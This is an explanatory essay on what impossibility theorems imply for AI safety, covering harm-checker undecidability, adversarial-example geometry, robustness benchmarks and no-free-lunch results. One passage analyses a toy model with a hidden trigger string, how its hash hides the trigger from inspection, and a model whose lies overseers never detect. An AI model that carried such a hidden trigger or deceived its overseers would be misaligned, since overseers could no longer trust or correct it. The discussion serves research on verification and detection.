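# What impossibility and existence theorems can and cannot show about AI safety

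## What an impossibility theorem says and what a safety argument adds to it

An impossibility theorem proves that no system or procedure of a stated kind can have a stated property. Computer science more or less began with one, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. Researchers have since applied this kind of argument to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of their theorems concern image classifiers and the slightly altered pictures that fool them. Others concern whether any training feedback can guarantee an honest AI, or whether any procedure can certify a system as safe. A related kind of theorem, the existence result, proves that at least one object of some kind exists. In safety work the object is usually a failing input, one on which a system does something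 it must not do. Most of these proofs are correct, but people disagree about what they imply for systems that people have built or might build.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), for example, proves that no algorithm can take any program and any input and determine whether running the program on that input will harm humans. Suppose we want to know whether a program T halts. We can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then performs a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so a perfect harm checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

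In January 2021 the Max Planck Society publicized this result in a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, claiming that control of a superintelligent AI, one far beyond the best human minds, would be "fundamentally impossible". Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that in practice, even in the best case, a judge of harmfulness will have an error rate that is positive but may be arbitrarily small.

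Control, as the paper defines it, means stopping a program if it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, so a gatekeeper can err by running a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one. The theorem shows that no gatekeeper can avoid both errors for every program. A gatekeeper can still let no harm through by blocking everything or, more usefully, by blocking whatever she cannot verify. Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that such caution gives up too much, because verification works only on highly restricted classes of programs, and a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would fall outside them. They may be right, but their reply depends on engineering and on what people want from such machines, and does not follow from the halting problem.

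### "For every" and "there is"

The harm theorem has the form "for every checker, there is a program that the checker misjudges or never judges." Swapping the order gives "there is a program that every checker misjudges or never judges," which is false. If one checker answers "harmful" to every program and another answers "harmless" to every program, one of them is right about any given program.

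The same swap causes trouble with AI models. "Every model has a failing input" allows each model to fail on a different input. "One input breaks every model" is a much stronger claim, which implies the first but doesn't follow from it. If the stronger claim holds, a single string posted on a forum works against every model. If only the weaker one holds, an attacker must start again with each model, and a company that learns of its own model's failing input can block it.

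Running two models with different failing inputs and letting each check the other sometimes helps a great deal. But if the pair is itself a system of the kind the theorem covers, it has a failing input too. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes a version of this point about certification. A single computer can simulate any collection of computable verifiers together with the rules for coordinating them. Since no single verifier can be a complete and always-terminating certifier, adding outside verifiers cannot produce one.

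Distributed computing has worked with an existence result of this kind for decades. *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process*, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, showed that any protocol by which computers without a common clock agree on a yes-or-no value might never finish, even if only one computer is faulty. One way around this is to have the computers toss coins to break deadlocks. Endless bad luck is still conceivable, but its probability is zero, hence the subtitle of the engineer Marc Brooker's blog post *Distributed Consensus* (2014), "Beating Impossibility with Probability One". Lynch (1989) remarked in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* that developers faced with such a proof usually carry on anyway, settle for success with sufficiently high probability, and perhaps become clearer about what their system accomplishes.

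### Cases, access, conditions and bounds

Lynch's developers replace one standard of performance with another. Worst-case performance is performance on the hardest admissible input. Average-case performance is expected performance over an input distribution, which assigns each possible input a probability. A model that errs on one question in a million has an excellent average and a terrible worst case. The average also depends on the distribution as much as on the model, so the same model can have a different average for schoolchildren than for burglars, because they ask different questions.

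How much a tester can learn about a failure depends on her access to the model. With black-box access she sees only its outputs, and with white-box access she can also inspect its internals. Some impossibility theorems hold even with white-box access. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads each program's code, runs it for as long as she likes, and must decide whether it will ever "open the safe". One of his programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026.

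Some theorems are conditional, meaning that they prove their conclusions only under an unproved assumption, often that some problem is hard to compute. Many results in complexity theory assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) reported, grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then this task is hard" is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think the task is hard.

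A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Suppose an agent carries out *n* steps and each fails with probability at most *p*. Then the probability that all of them succeed is at least 1 − *np*. If *p* is one per cent, this guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of success over ten steps. Over four hundred steps the lower bound is −3, which is vacuous because a probability is never negative. Because the bound depends on *n* and *p*, a theorem that is informative about a toy system can be vacuous when applied to a deployed one.

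### From the theorem to the safety claim

Anyone who argues from a theorem to a conclusion about a real AI system therefore needs more than the theorem. The argument has to establish that:

1. the premises hold of the real system;
2. the property ruled out is the one that safety needs;
3. the bound means something at realistic sizes;
4. someone or something reaches the failure;
5. the failure matters.

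Physicists have the longest experience with the premises, since they have been proving "no-go theorems" for about a century. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines such a theorem as one showing that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption must be given up. The theorem does not determine which one. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes a case where physicists gave up the wrong thing. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula listed five conditions under which the symmetries of space and time cannot combine, except trivially, with the internal symmetries of particles. Work on combining them largely stopped. Within a few years three groups had combined them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry, and none of their first papers cited the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed,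 without including it among the five conditions, that a particular algebraic structure, the Lie algebra, must represent the symmetries. Supersymmetry uses a more general structure.

In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) recalls, among other examples, a careful early-twentieth-century proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The proof tacitly assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant while it burns its fuel. Lipton advises treating a proof that no X can solve problem Y as a reason to look hard at methods outside X.

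Looking outside X may not help much, however. The undecidability theorems assume unlimited memory and running time, which no real computer has. *The Ineliminable Anchor* grants that any fixed, finite stretch of a system's future can be checked by simulating it. But Pérez-Acle proves that even with a time limit, any checker that is always correct must spend essentially the whole limit on at least one program. Dropping the unrealistic assumption makes checking possible, but the time it takes may be just as prohibitive.

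Most overstatements go wrong at the second step, about the property. Dardashti observes that proving one goal impossible does not prove that a weaker goal, which would follow from it, is also impossible. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) makes a related point about Bell's theorem, which rules out a large class of classical explanations of quantum experiments. He argues that such results are striking when the question is what nature is like, but that some of them have no force when the question is what a classical machine could be built to imitate. He writes that "one must do more than just state them" to turn them into no-go theorems. The gatekeeper's weaker goal is to admit every program on an agreed list of must-haves and refuse every dangerous one, while being free to admit or refuse the rest. Pérez-Acle works out when a checkable rule can do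 that.

Whether a failure is reached depends partly on whether someone is looking for it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to refer to the gatekeeper and contradict her verdict, and found that the obstruction was produced by adversaries and was not typical. That is reassuring about accidents but not about attackers. Heavy use can also expose rare failures without an attacker. A model that fails on one input in a billion and receives a billion inputs a day fails about daily. The harm a failure does depends on where the model is used, since the same error rate can produce a mislabelled holiday photograph or a mistaken bank transfer.

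Two recent papers show how easy it is to skip these steps. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites undecidability and hardness results to support the claim that alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, "is not solvable". He also grants that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. His evidence supports the narrower claim that no general procedure can certify alignment across open-ended conditions, which is how he puts it in much of the text, though not in the title. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) opens its argument under the heading "A Proof of Logical Impossibility" and concludes that we must choose between limiting AI capability, accepting some unverifiable risk, and inventing safety methods beyond today's verification techniques. If such methods can be invented, the argument shows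 a limit of current techniques rather than a logical impossibility.

### Existence, measure, search cost and detectability

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions about failing inputs as one. The first is whether a failing input exists. The second is the measure of the set of failing inputs, meaning the share of inputs that fail, weighted by how likely each input is under a stated distribution. The third is how much time, money or computation someone needs to find a failing input. The fourth is whether a tester or monitor with stated access could detect that a failing input exists, or that one has just arrived.

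A toy system shows the difference between an impossibility theorem and a safety argument. Its model accepts any 128-bit string and behaves perfectly on all but one secret string, on which it does something terrible, so a failing input certainly exists.

There are 2^128 possible strings, about 3.4 × 10^38. If users send random ones, the measure of failure is about 3 × 10^−39, and nobody will ever see it happen. But if the builder prints the secret string on a leaflet and one message in a thousand then contains it, the measure rises to one in a thousand, even though the model hasn't changed.

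Search cost depends on the searcher. The builder's is nil. An outsider with black-box access has nothing better than guessing, and needs 2^127 guesses on average; at a trillion guesses a second that takes about five billion billion years. An outsider with white-box access may need a minute, if the code simply compares each input with a stored copy of the secret. So a cautious builder stores only a hash of it, a 256-bit fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string and, as far as anyone knows, impossible to reverse except by trial. Now white-box access reveals the lock and not the key. (The phrase "as far as anyone knows" makes this a conditional claim.)

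How hard it is to detect a problem does not exactly match how hard it is to find the failing input. A black-box tester who tries a trillion random strings has about a 3 × 10^−27 chance of noticing anything, because the model behaves identically to a harmless twin on every string but one. A white-box reader of the hashed version sees a suspicious comparison and can refuse the model for that reason alone. She still cannot tell whether a failing input exists, because the builder might have stored 256 random bits that do not match the hash of any 128-bit string. If the builder confesses and people believe him, everyone knows that the string exists, but finding it is as hard as before. A monitor on incoming traffic cannot distinguish the secret string from any other random string until the model has acted on it.

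A failure can also have large measure and require no search to trigger, yet go undetected. For example, a model's overseers may never detect that it lies in answer to half of all questions if nobody can check those answers.

Alfonseca and colleagues list a problem similar to the toy system's, the "password checker problem" of deciding whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs. For the toy system, an algorithm can decide it by trying every string, provided the model always replies. That takes 2^128 runs, so decidability has no practical use in this case.

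### Kinds of theorem, and how a survey reads them

Which of the four questions a theorem answers depends largely on how its proof works. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorts the theorems under five headings: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. The sorting below is narrower. It groups theorems by how the proof works and gives the survey's nearest heading for each group, though the match is rough.

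| Kind of proof | How it works | What it delivers | Nearest survey heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | In a space of very many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any region that is not tiny | The share of inputs that have an error nearby; no search cost | None |
| Averaging | Over all possible ways of labelling the data, every learner's average score comes out equal | Average performance across all problems; nothing about a particular one | Induction |
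| Underdetermination | Two systems agree on everything the trainer observes and differ elsewhere | A limit on detectability from that evidence | Indistinguishability, induction |
| Undecidability | A perfect checker would solve the halting problem, or let someone build a program that contradicts it | For every checker, the existence of a program it cannot handle | Deduction |
| Computational hardness | A fast method would also solve a problem that experts believe has no fast solution | A worst-case cost, usually conditional | Intractability |

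The survey's "tradeoffs" heading, which has no row of its own in the table, applies to results in which two desirable properties cannot both hold in full. A safety argument based on such a result has to show that people need both properties.

Some writers merge the last two rows. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses "unverifiability" for both undecidability and PSPACE-hardness, which means being at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The shared conclusion is that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. The single term is convenient, but undecidability needs no further assumption, whereas PSPACE-hardness implies intractability only if PSPACE-hard problems have no fast algorithms, and then only for the worst instances.

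Brcic and Yampolskiy are fairly restrained about what the theorems show. They found some theorems too specific, or dependent on implicit assumptions that limit their application, and concluded that the deductive ones rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Brcic calls the results guidelines, reminders and warnings for safety researchers, and quotes Lipton's advice about looking outside X.

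Yampolskiy goes much further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which he wrote alone. He argues that controlling AI requires solving sub-problems already known to be unsolvable, so a solution "would imply that multiple established results are wrong". This follows if control does require solving them. But the theorems rule out solving those sub-problems for every program or without any error. A control scheme that covered one restricted class of systems, or that refused whatever it could not verify, would contradict none of them.

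## Adversarial examples and the geometry of high dimensions

In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err are called adversarial examples. Researchers proposed many defences over the next five years, but attackers soon broke most of them. This led some people to ask whether better training could ever help. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that applies to every possible classifier, regardless of its design or training. The theorem puts a lower limit on the share of inputs that the classifier either gets wrong or would get wrong after a small change. The proof is short and uses a property of high-dimensional space that has little to do with neural networks. The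 theorem's implications for photographs depend almost entirely on one constant in the bound.

### Concentration of measure

A picture made of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. The surface of a sphere is the simplest space in which to see the difficulty. The Southern Hemisphere covers half of the Earth's surface, and adding everything within 0.1 radians of it, a strip about 640 kilometres wide, raises the share to 55 per cent. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, adding a strip of the same angular width to a hemisphere raises the share from half to more than 99 per cent.

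This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to a fixed total, which is 1 on a sphere of radius 1. With 1,001 coordinates, the average square is 1/1,001, so a typical coordinate is about 0.03. If we treat one coordinate as height above the equator, almost every point has a height between −0.1 and 0.1, and a strip 0.1 wide north of the equator covers nearly all of the Northern Hemisphere. The same is true of any equator, because any direction can be treated as height.

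Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, every set that is not too small lies within a short distance of almost every point. An isoperimetric inequality that Lévy and Pellegrino published in 1951 extends the result from half-spheres to sets of any shape. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, the region within a given distance of it is at least as large as the region within that distance of a half-sphere. A set made of scattered blotches, for example, grows faster than a half-sphere because it has more border.

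### The theorem step by step

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to a classifier that labels every point on the sphere. An attacker may move an input up to a distance *e*, measured along the surface.

1. Choose a class, say "cat", whose label covers at most half of the sphere. At most one class can cover more than half, so nearly any class will do.
2. The points with some other label then cover at least half.
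3. Add every point within distance *e* of those points. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged region leaves out at most √(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)*e*²/2) of the sphere.
4. A cat picture is safe only if the classifier labels it "cat" and no point within *e* of it has another label. So every safe picture lies in the part left out.
5. Let *V* be the highest density that cat pictures reach anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread. The chance that a random cat picture falls in the part left out is at most *V* times the size of that part.

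So with probability at least 1 − *V*√(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)*e*²/2), a random cat picture is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance *e*.

If *n* = 1,001 and *e* = 0.1, the exponent is −5, and the part left out is at most 0.42 per cent of the sphere. If *V* = 1, at least 99.6 per cent of cat pictures are therefore misclassified or attackable. The bound becomes vacuous once *V* passes about 237. At *V* = 1,000, for example, it is 1 − 4.2, or −3.2.

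### What *V* measures

*V* measures how tightly a class is packed. A class spread evenly over a thousandth of the sphere has *V* = 1,000, and one spread evenly over the whole sphere has *V* = 1. The 99.6 per cent figure is for a class with *V* = 1, which makes it less striking than it looks. If cats are spread evenly over the whole sphere and the label "cat" covers at most half of it, the classifier gets at least half of the cats wrong before anyone attacks it.

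In high dimensions, a class can be tightly packed in this sense and still seem to cover a large region. Suppose all the cats live in the Northern Hemisphere and all the dogs in the Southern, each at least 0.1 from the equator. The cats' region stretches from the pole to within six degrees of the equator, but it makes up at most 0.42 per cent of the sphere, so *V* is at least 237 and the bound is vacuous. It should be vacuous here, because a classifier that answers "cat" throughout the Northern Hemisphere and "dog" throughout the Southern classifies every animal correctly, and no step shorter than 0.1 from any animal changes its answer.

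The narrow strip between the two regions contains more than 99 per cent of the space. The dispute over *V* is therefore mostly about whether real classes have narrow gaps between them.

### From the sphere to pictures

Real pictures do not lie on a sphere. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, they lie in a cube with *n* dimensions, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a second theorem. When *e* is ordinary straight-line distance, at least 1 − *U* exp(−π*e*²)/(2π*e*) of a class is misclassified or attackable, where *U* is the class's highest density in the cube. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, noticed that the proof gives π.)

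This formula no longer contains the dimension *n*, although the cube gets larger as *n* grows. For *U* = 1 and *e* = 1, the bound is 99.3 per cent in any number of dimensions. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a colour picture 32 pixels square, two random points are about 23 apart. A distance of 1 amounts to changing each pixel value by fewer than five of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see.

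But *U* can be extremely large for pictures. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If the only constraint on a class were that it avoided one per cent of the brightness range for each value, it would occupy about 10^−657 of the cube, so *U* would be at least 10^657. Real pictures are far more constrained, because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour.

The choice of distance matters too. Most robustness tests limit the largest change to any single pixel value, often to 8/255. With that limit, the formula gives about −4 even when *U* = 1. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that some sets grow almost as slowly as the bound allows, so a better proof would not remove the weakness in general. A sharper form of the bound gives a stronger guarantee when there are many classes and at least one label covers very little of the cube.

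They also prove a weaker statement, that at least one member of a class has an adversarial example. For this the class need only occupy ½ exp(−π*e*²) of the cube, a fraction that becomes tiny as the size of the allowed change, *e*, grows. The weaker statement holds for much more tightly packed classes because it doesn't establish how common adversarial examples are. The condition is easy to meet if *e* is as large as the cube's diameter, but a change of that size is not small.

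Adding pixels need not make classifiers more vulnerable, although many people had read the geometry as showing that it does. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. If every classifier for the small digits is vulnerable at distance *e*, then every classifier for digits twice as wide is vulnerable at distance 2*e*, and the reverse also holds. This follows from converting one kind of classifier into the other. For example, a classifier for small digits can read large ones by first averaging each block, which at least halves the attacker's change. Doubling the picture's width also doubles its length as a vector, so the attack stays the same size relative to the picture. *U* grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

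The experiments fitted this. Ordinary classifiers became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures as well as clean ones, largely restored the predicted doubling. The researchers then compared digits 56 pixels square (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (3,072 values) that also has ten classes. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to photographs being more varied and so having a smaller *U*.

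"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" lists several ways to escape the bounds. The data may be extremely dense in places, or may lie on a thin surface with no volume, which makes *U* infinite. Adding a little random noise to each picture gives the surface some volume and makes the density finite, though it may still be far too high for the bound to be meaningful. A classifier may also answer "don't know" over most of the cube, reduce pictures to fewer dimensions before labelling them, or be built so that finding an attack takes too much computation. The paper calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because every problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures. It still suggests that the limits for complex pictures may be much worse than people would intuitively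 expect.

### Changed predictions and true errors

If cats evenly fill the sphere's Northern Hemisphere and dogs fill the Southern, then *V* = 2. Even for a classifier that labels every point correctly, the theorem implies that at least 99.2 per cent of cats have an adversarial example within 0.1. But all of these examples lie south of the equator, where the animals are dogs, so the classifier is right to label them "dog".

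Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish between definitions of a successful attack. Under a changed-prediction definition, an attack succeeds if altering the input changes the classifier's answer. Under a true-error definition, which they recommend, it succeeds only if the new answer is wrong for the altered input. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new answer with the original input's true class, which is equivalent to checking for a changed prediction whenever the classifier got the original right. A perfect classifier can be highly vulnerable under the changed-prediction definition even though it makes no true errors at any distance from the original input.

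Counting changed predictions can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer yes when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the correct list has ten features, the learned list has a hundred, and each feature is present in half of all inputs. An attacker must alter about fifty features on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most eleven on average to cause a true error. The attacker can add the missing features from the correct list, so that the correct answer is yes, while the learned rule still answers no.

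In high dimensions, concentration of measure can place nearly every input close to a classifier's error region, the set of inputs it gets wrong, even when that region is small. For random strings of *n* bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that if a classifier errs on 1 per cent of strings, then about half of all strings lie within 1.17√*n* bit changes of an error. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes, and 99 per cent of strings lie within twice that distance. Diochnos and colleagues state that the bounds proved so far do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

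For photographs the two definitions nearly agree, because a change too small to notice hardly ever turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Whether the theorems apply to photographs therefore depends mainly on how they are distributed.

### Measuring real pictures

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, found a way to test this on actual data. For a classifier that errs on a given share of pictures, they ask how few pictures could be within reach of an error. The number depends on where the errors lie, and it is smaller if they are far from most other pictures than if they are scattered among them. The arrangement that leaves the fewest pictures within reach sets the minimum for any classifier with that error rate.

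Nobody can search every possible error region, and the researchers have only a sample of pictures from the full distribution, so they limit the search to simple shapes. For attacks that can change each pixel value only by a limited amount, they find the most densely packed training pictures, group them into clusters, cover the clusters with boxes, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They adjust the boxes until the region contains the required share of pictures and an attack could push as few others as possible into it, then check the result on test pictures. They prove that the best region of this kind approaches the true limit as the number of boxes and pictures grows, though their search may not find that region.

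In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with a single flat cut through the space. They first tried this on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer, 84.13 per cent, and got 84.18 per cent. The older method found nothing useful on the same data. The table compares the results of both searches with those of a network that Madry and colleagues trained against attacks in 2018.

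| Pictures and largest change to a pixel value | Source of the error region | Pictures in error | Pictures in or within reach of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Search with boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Search with a flat cut | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Search with boxes | 14.22% | 29.21% |
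| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Search with boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Search with a flat cut | 5.22% | 6.28% |

On the digits, the trained network looked close to the limit until the flat cut showed that the limit was much lower. On the photographs, a region containing 5.22 per cent of the pictures had only about another one per cent within reach, so concentration of measure has little effect on them at this scale of change. Mahloujifar and colleagues had already concluded that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope", and the later numbers support that conclusion more strongly.

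Still, the searches find regions rather than classifiers. One could define a classifier that gives the true label outside the region and a wrong label inside it, but writing it down requires knowing all the true labels. Both groups say that there may be no learning method that can find it. So this reply to an impossibility theorem is an existence result, and it leaves open how hard the robust classifier would be to find.

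### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call data "concentrated" when nearly all of it sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The term is confusing because concentrated data make robustness possible, even though concentration of measure makes it difficult. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data "localized" instead, which is a clearer term.

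Pal and colleagues first prove that robustness requires localization. If a classifier is robust at distance *e*, its safe cats lie inside the region labelled "cat", at least *e* from the border. Shaving a thin layer off a region in many dimensions removes almost all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions keeps about 10^−46 of its volume when its radius shrinks to 0.9. So the safe cats fit into a tiny volume. With balanced classes this applies to every class, but with unbalanced classes a classifier can be robust with less localization. If 95 per cent of pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust.

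Localization alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because cats and dogs might be concentrated in the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, under which each class has its own small region and hardly any of its members fall within 2*e* of another class's region. There is then a robust classifier that labels everything within *e* of the cats' region "cat" and does the same for the other classes.

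Pal and colleagues also give an example on the sphere. One class gathers around a single point *P*, with the distance from *P* spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class fills the rest of the sphere. The first class becomes infinitely dense at *P*, so *V* is infinite and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from *P* separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move an input by 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. Pal and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict earlier theorems, because their guarantees require more evenly spread data.

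They argue that natural images must be localized because people recognize them robustly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localized some image classes are. They shrank pictures of vegetable seeds, food, and scenes made by ten AI image generators to several resolutions, then estimated the volume of the smallest box, suitably rotated, that held each class. For an average class of seeds at 64 pixels square, they estimated that *U* is at least about 10^9,700. With *U* that large and the small changes that attackers need, the cube theorem's bound is far below zero.

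The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would make the bound useful. Each class of seeds had only 300 original pictures, which the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated and filtered into at least 30,000. A box around a sample can also miss rarer members of the class.

### Robustness in 2026

Classifiers have become more robust, but less so than the geometry of natural images seems to allow. *RobustBench*, the standard public leaderboard, runs classifiers through AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and records how many pictures they still label correctly. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. The 2018 network in the table above got 47 per cent of pictures right under attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined a 2023 network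 that gets 71 per cent right. Its error rate under attack is about what the boxes had suggested was possible in 2019, but the flat cut would allow a much lower one. These scores may also overstate robustness, since a stronger attack could lower them.

Robust classification remains harder on larger photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Two of the classifiers had nearly equal accuracy on clean pictures, at 75.0 and 75.3 per cent, but scored 53.6 and 38.8 per cent under attack. The geometry of the data sets the same limit for every classifier, so it cannot explain the difference.

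The most puzzling evidence comes from the second half of the work by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who trained 192 networks on their three collections at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They used four architectures, each with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or AI denoising. For each network, they measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify 90 per cent of the pictures it had got right. As the pictures grew, the change needed for the most robust network at each resolution fell about sixfold on food, fifteenfold on seeds and more than twentyfold on generated scenes. Forcing a particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, took on average only two to four times as much change.

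The larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If *U* stayed the same at every resolution, the cube theorem would guarantee attacks of the same total size, so the change per value would fall 39-fold. If the larger pictures were mere enlargements, like the digits made of blocks, the best possible classifier could withstand just as large a change per value as before. The observed factors lie between these two cases. Vulnerability therefore rises with resolution, as people once thought the geometry predicted, but *U* is so large that the theorem cannot explain the increase. The researchers do not settle whether the cause is geometry, the data or the way networks are built.

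Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that attributes adversarial examples to flaws in the networks. They adjusted random noise until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real pictures of any one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. When the region classified as "cat" extends in so many directions, part of it will lie close to every picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best network's regions had about 250.

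The correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears. The search begins with noise that already varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, so the search's results will look almost as varied as the noise did. This could produce much of the correlation, whatever causes the fragility. The finding that networks give confident labels to static, which no person would do, does not depend on the correlation.

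### Reading too much or too little into the theorem

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing that any classifier that divides a sphere or cube into a few sizeable regions is susceptible to adversarial examples, because most points are close to a point in another region. This holds for points spread evenly over the cube. Viewed as images, nearly all of these points look like television static, and few people care how a classifier labels static. People who over-read the result usually focus on the phrase "any classifier" and overlook this assumption about the data.

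Even Prescott and colleagues, who did most to test the premise, overstate its consequences slightly when they write in their introduction that concentrated image distributions would rule out any robust image classifier. Under the true-error definition they use, a perfect classifier would still be robust. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more exact, calling the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

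Photographs fail the theorem's premise, but other data may satisfy it. Where inputs resemble random bits or are otherwise spread out, a small change to almost any input can produce an error, even if the classifier's error rate is only 1 per cent. Changing the architecture will not help unless it removes the errors. Anyone who relies on a low error rate in such a setting needs to know whether an attacker can alter the inputs.

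The theorem also implies that robustness at a worthwhile distance requires the safe members of each class to fit into a very small part of the space, and Pal and colleagues conclude that designers should build classifiers around those small regions. Most current networks must label every input, including static. Letting them answer "don't know" outside the regions where real pictures lie would remove many of the nearby wrong answers. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, an attacker could still push a good picture into the "don't know" region, which would cause a refusal instead of an error.

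## No-free-lunch theorems

A learning algorithm takes examples with known answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, all such algorithms do equally well on average on cases they have not seen. Wolpert (1996) proved this in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for an input that gives a high or low value. Some philosophers have read the results as a radical form of David Hume's doubt that past experience can justify any prediction. Like the theorem about the sphere, the no-free-lunch theorems average over an even spread, but of problems instead of pictures. How relevant they are to real systems depends on whether real problems are spread evenly.

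### A proof with three berries

Suppose a red, a blue and a white berry are each either safe or poisonous. A learner finds out whether the red and blue berries are safe and has to predict whether the white one is. In the theorems' terms, the berries are inputs, "safe" and "poisonous" are labels, and a target is a complete assignment of labels to inputs. Three inputs and two labels give eight targets. The table shows how two learners that make opposite predictions do on these targets.

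| Red | Blue | White | Learner who expects white to match blue | Learner who expects white to differ from blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
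| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Every learner is right on four of the eight targets. The targets form four pairs, and the two targets in each pair agree on red and blue but differ on white. Both give the learner the same evidence, so she makes the same prediction for both and is right on exactly one. If she tosses a coin instead, she is right on four targets on average.

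The same pairing works for any number of inputs, as long as at least one is unseen. Wolpert counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, because a learner can get the others right from memory. With two labels, the average error on unseen inputs is one half for every learner.

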